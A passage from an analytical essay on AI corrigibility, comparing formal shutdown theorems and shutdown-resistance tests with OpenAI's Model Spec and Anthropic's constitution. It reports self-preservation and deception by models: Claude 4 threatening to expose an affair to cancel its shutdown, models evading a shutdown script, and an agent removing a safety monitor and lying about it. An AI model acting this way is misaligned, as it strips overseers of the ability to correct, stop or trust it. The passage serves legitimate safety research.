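Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would score as fully compliant on their test if it manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown. The test therefore covers Thornley's first requirement but not his second. An experiment that Anthropic reported in 2025 comes closer to testing the second. According to Thorstad, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

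Blackmail is also an attempt to gain power over a person, and the theorems about POWER don't cover that kind of power. Biyani and colleagues cite those theorems as a reason to expect resistance, but they count how often models fail to stop and don't calculate anyone's POWER. To calculate it for a coding agent, someone would have to list the states the agent could reach and decide which reward functions to average over. The Dreamland example showed how much the result depends on that list of states.

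The forecast from Krakovna and Kramár's theorem about agents in unfamiliar situations is easier to compare with these results. In Thorstad's account, the proof swaps rewards, as Turner's did. If a goal makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces a goal that makes a patient agent stay on. If every goal that fits the training is equally likely, the agent shuts down at most half the time, and less often if there are more such states.

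With signatures available, even Qwen stopped far more often than that. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the models' training presumably included many instructions to stop. It supports Thorstad's view that trained agents carry over what they have learned, so that some of the remaining goals are much more likely than others. But Qwen's non-compliance rate was 0.9 percent on one set of programming tasks and 11.7 percent on another, so what a model learns about stopping in one setting doesn't carry over completely to others.

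The formal definitions of reward hacking are also hard to apply to the quiz. A model that dodges the script answers more questions, so the number of answers is a bad proxy if the user cares more about the shutdown. The pair of rewards is then hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, but it would be equally hackable if every model complied. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition compares a trained policy with a base policy by their true reward. In the original quiz, nobody had said whether the user preferred the answers or the shutdown, so there was no agreed true reward to use.

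### What the laboratories ask for

OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. In OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company calls it a "formal framework", but it consists of principles and examples in ordinary language. The revision of 29 October 2026 added a section on human oversight, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes in detail. OpenAI's models must remain "corrigible", and no developer or user can override this. Its requirements match the 2015 list surprisingly well:

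| Soares and colleagues, 2015 | Model Spec, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tolerate or assist correction and shutdown | Cooperate when authorised people monitor, evaluate, modify, replace or shut down the model |
| Don't manipulate or deceive the programmers | Don't hide or misrepresent relevant information, or evade monitoring |
| Repair safety measures, or at least report the breakage | Report signs of dangerous or hidden behaviour through proper channels |
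| Preserve people's control, including over new systems | Preserve people's control over future models too |

All the formal definitions compared earlier leave out the third item, and most weaken the second. The Model Spec keeps some version of all four. The flattering chatbot that fakes its retraining can satisfy Thornley's definition but not the Model Spec's, because it hides relevant information from the people trying to correct it. Nayebi's agent, which chooses its true statements to win approval, would also fail the Model Spec's definition if it left out something important.

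The reason given for the rule is also close to the original idea of Soares and colleagues, who wanted a system that somehow understood that it might be flawed. According to 日本時事新聞, a model shouldn't override the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for governing it, because its judgement may be wrong even when it is confident. The robot in the off-switch game, by contrast, disables the switch once it is confident enough.

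Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development, and the reason is again that present models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This wording fits the first and fourth items on the 2015 list better than the third, because a system can leave a broken safeguard unrepaired without undermining oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action.

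Both companies describe what they want more fully than the theorists do, but they don't prove anything about whether a system will behave that way. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants its models to use good judgement where instructions run out "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". The theorems about the off-switch game were attempts to find out when an agent can do both. Mowshowitz welcomes the new section on oversight, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The shortage of hard examples matters more for a concept with open texture, because a document without definitions relies on examples to settle the concept's boundaries. Mathematicians could not have learned whether a picture frame was a polyhedron by looking at more cubes and pyramids.

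Under the revision, models should also treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or test. This is a sensible response to models like Gemini that suspect a trick, though Mowshowitz asks why it mentions only side effects.

OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its rewritten rulebook (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. By the 2015 list, this is a clear failure of corrigibility, because the agent both broke a safeguard and lied about it. But if nobody had asked the agent to shut down, it could still have passed ShutdownMod and satisfied Thornley's definition.

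### Ideal agents and particular models

Defenders of the theorems can reply that nobody meant them as forecasts about Gemini or Grok. Omohundro defined a drive as a tendency that is present unless someone counteracts it, and developers work hard to counteract this one. Turner and colleagues said that their results about optimal policies don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. The commenter who rejected the distinction between narrow and general convergence made a similar argument about the quiz. Current models are strongly inclined to follow instructions and don't yet reason enough about what would help them do well at long tasks, so we should expect a sufficiently insistent instruction to stop them from resisting.

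This is a good defence of the theorems, which apply only to agents that meet their assumptions. It is less helpful to people who use the theorems as evidence about real systems. If a model that resists shutdown confirms the theory, and one that complies only shows that it isn't yet capable enough, no shutdown test could count against the theory.

The commenter made one testable prediction, that this kind of reasoning will get stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. The evidence so far is mixed. In Palisade's quiz, the most capable models resisted most. In ShutdownMod, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 almost never ignored a request whose signature they could check, while the much weaker Qwen ignored such requests most often. But the two tests are very different, and developers may have trained the newer models to handle shutdown requests. A fairer test would be to train copies of one model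 on tasks of different lengths, without any examples of shutdown, and compare how often they stop when asked.
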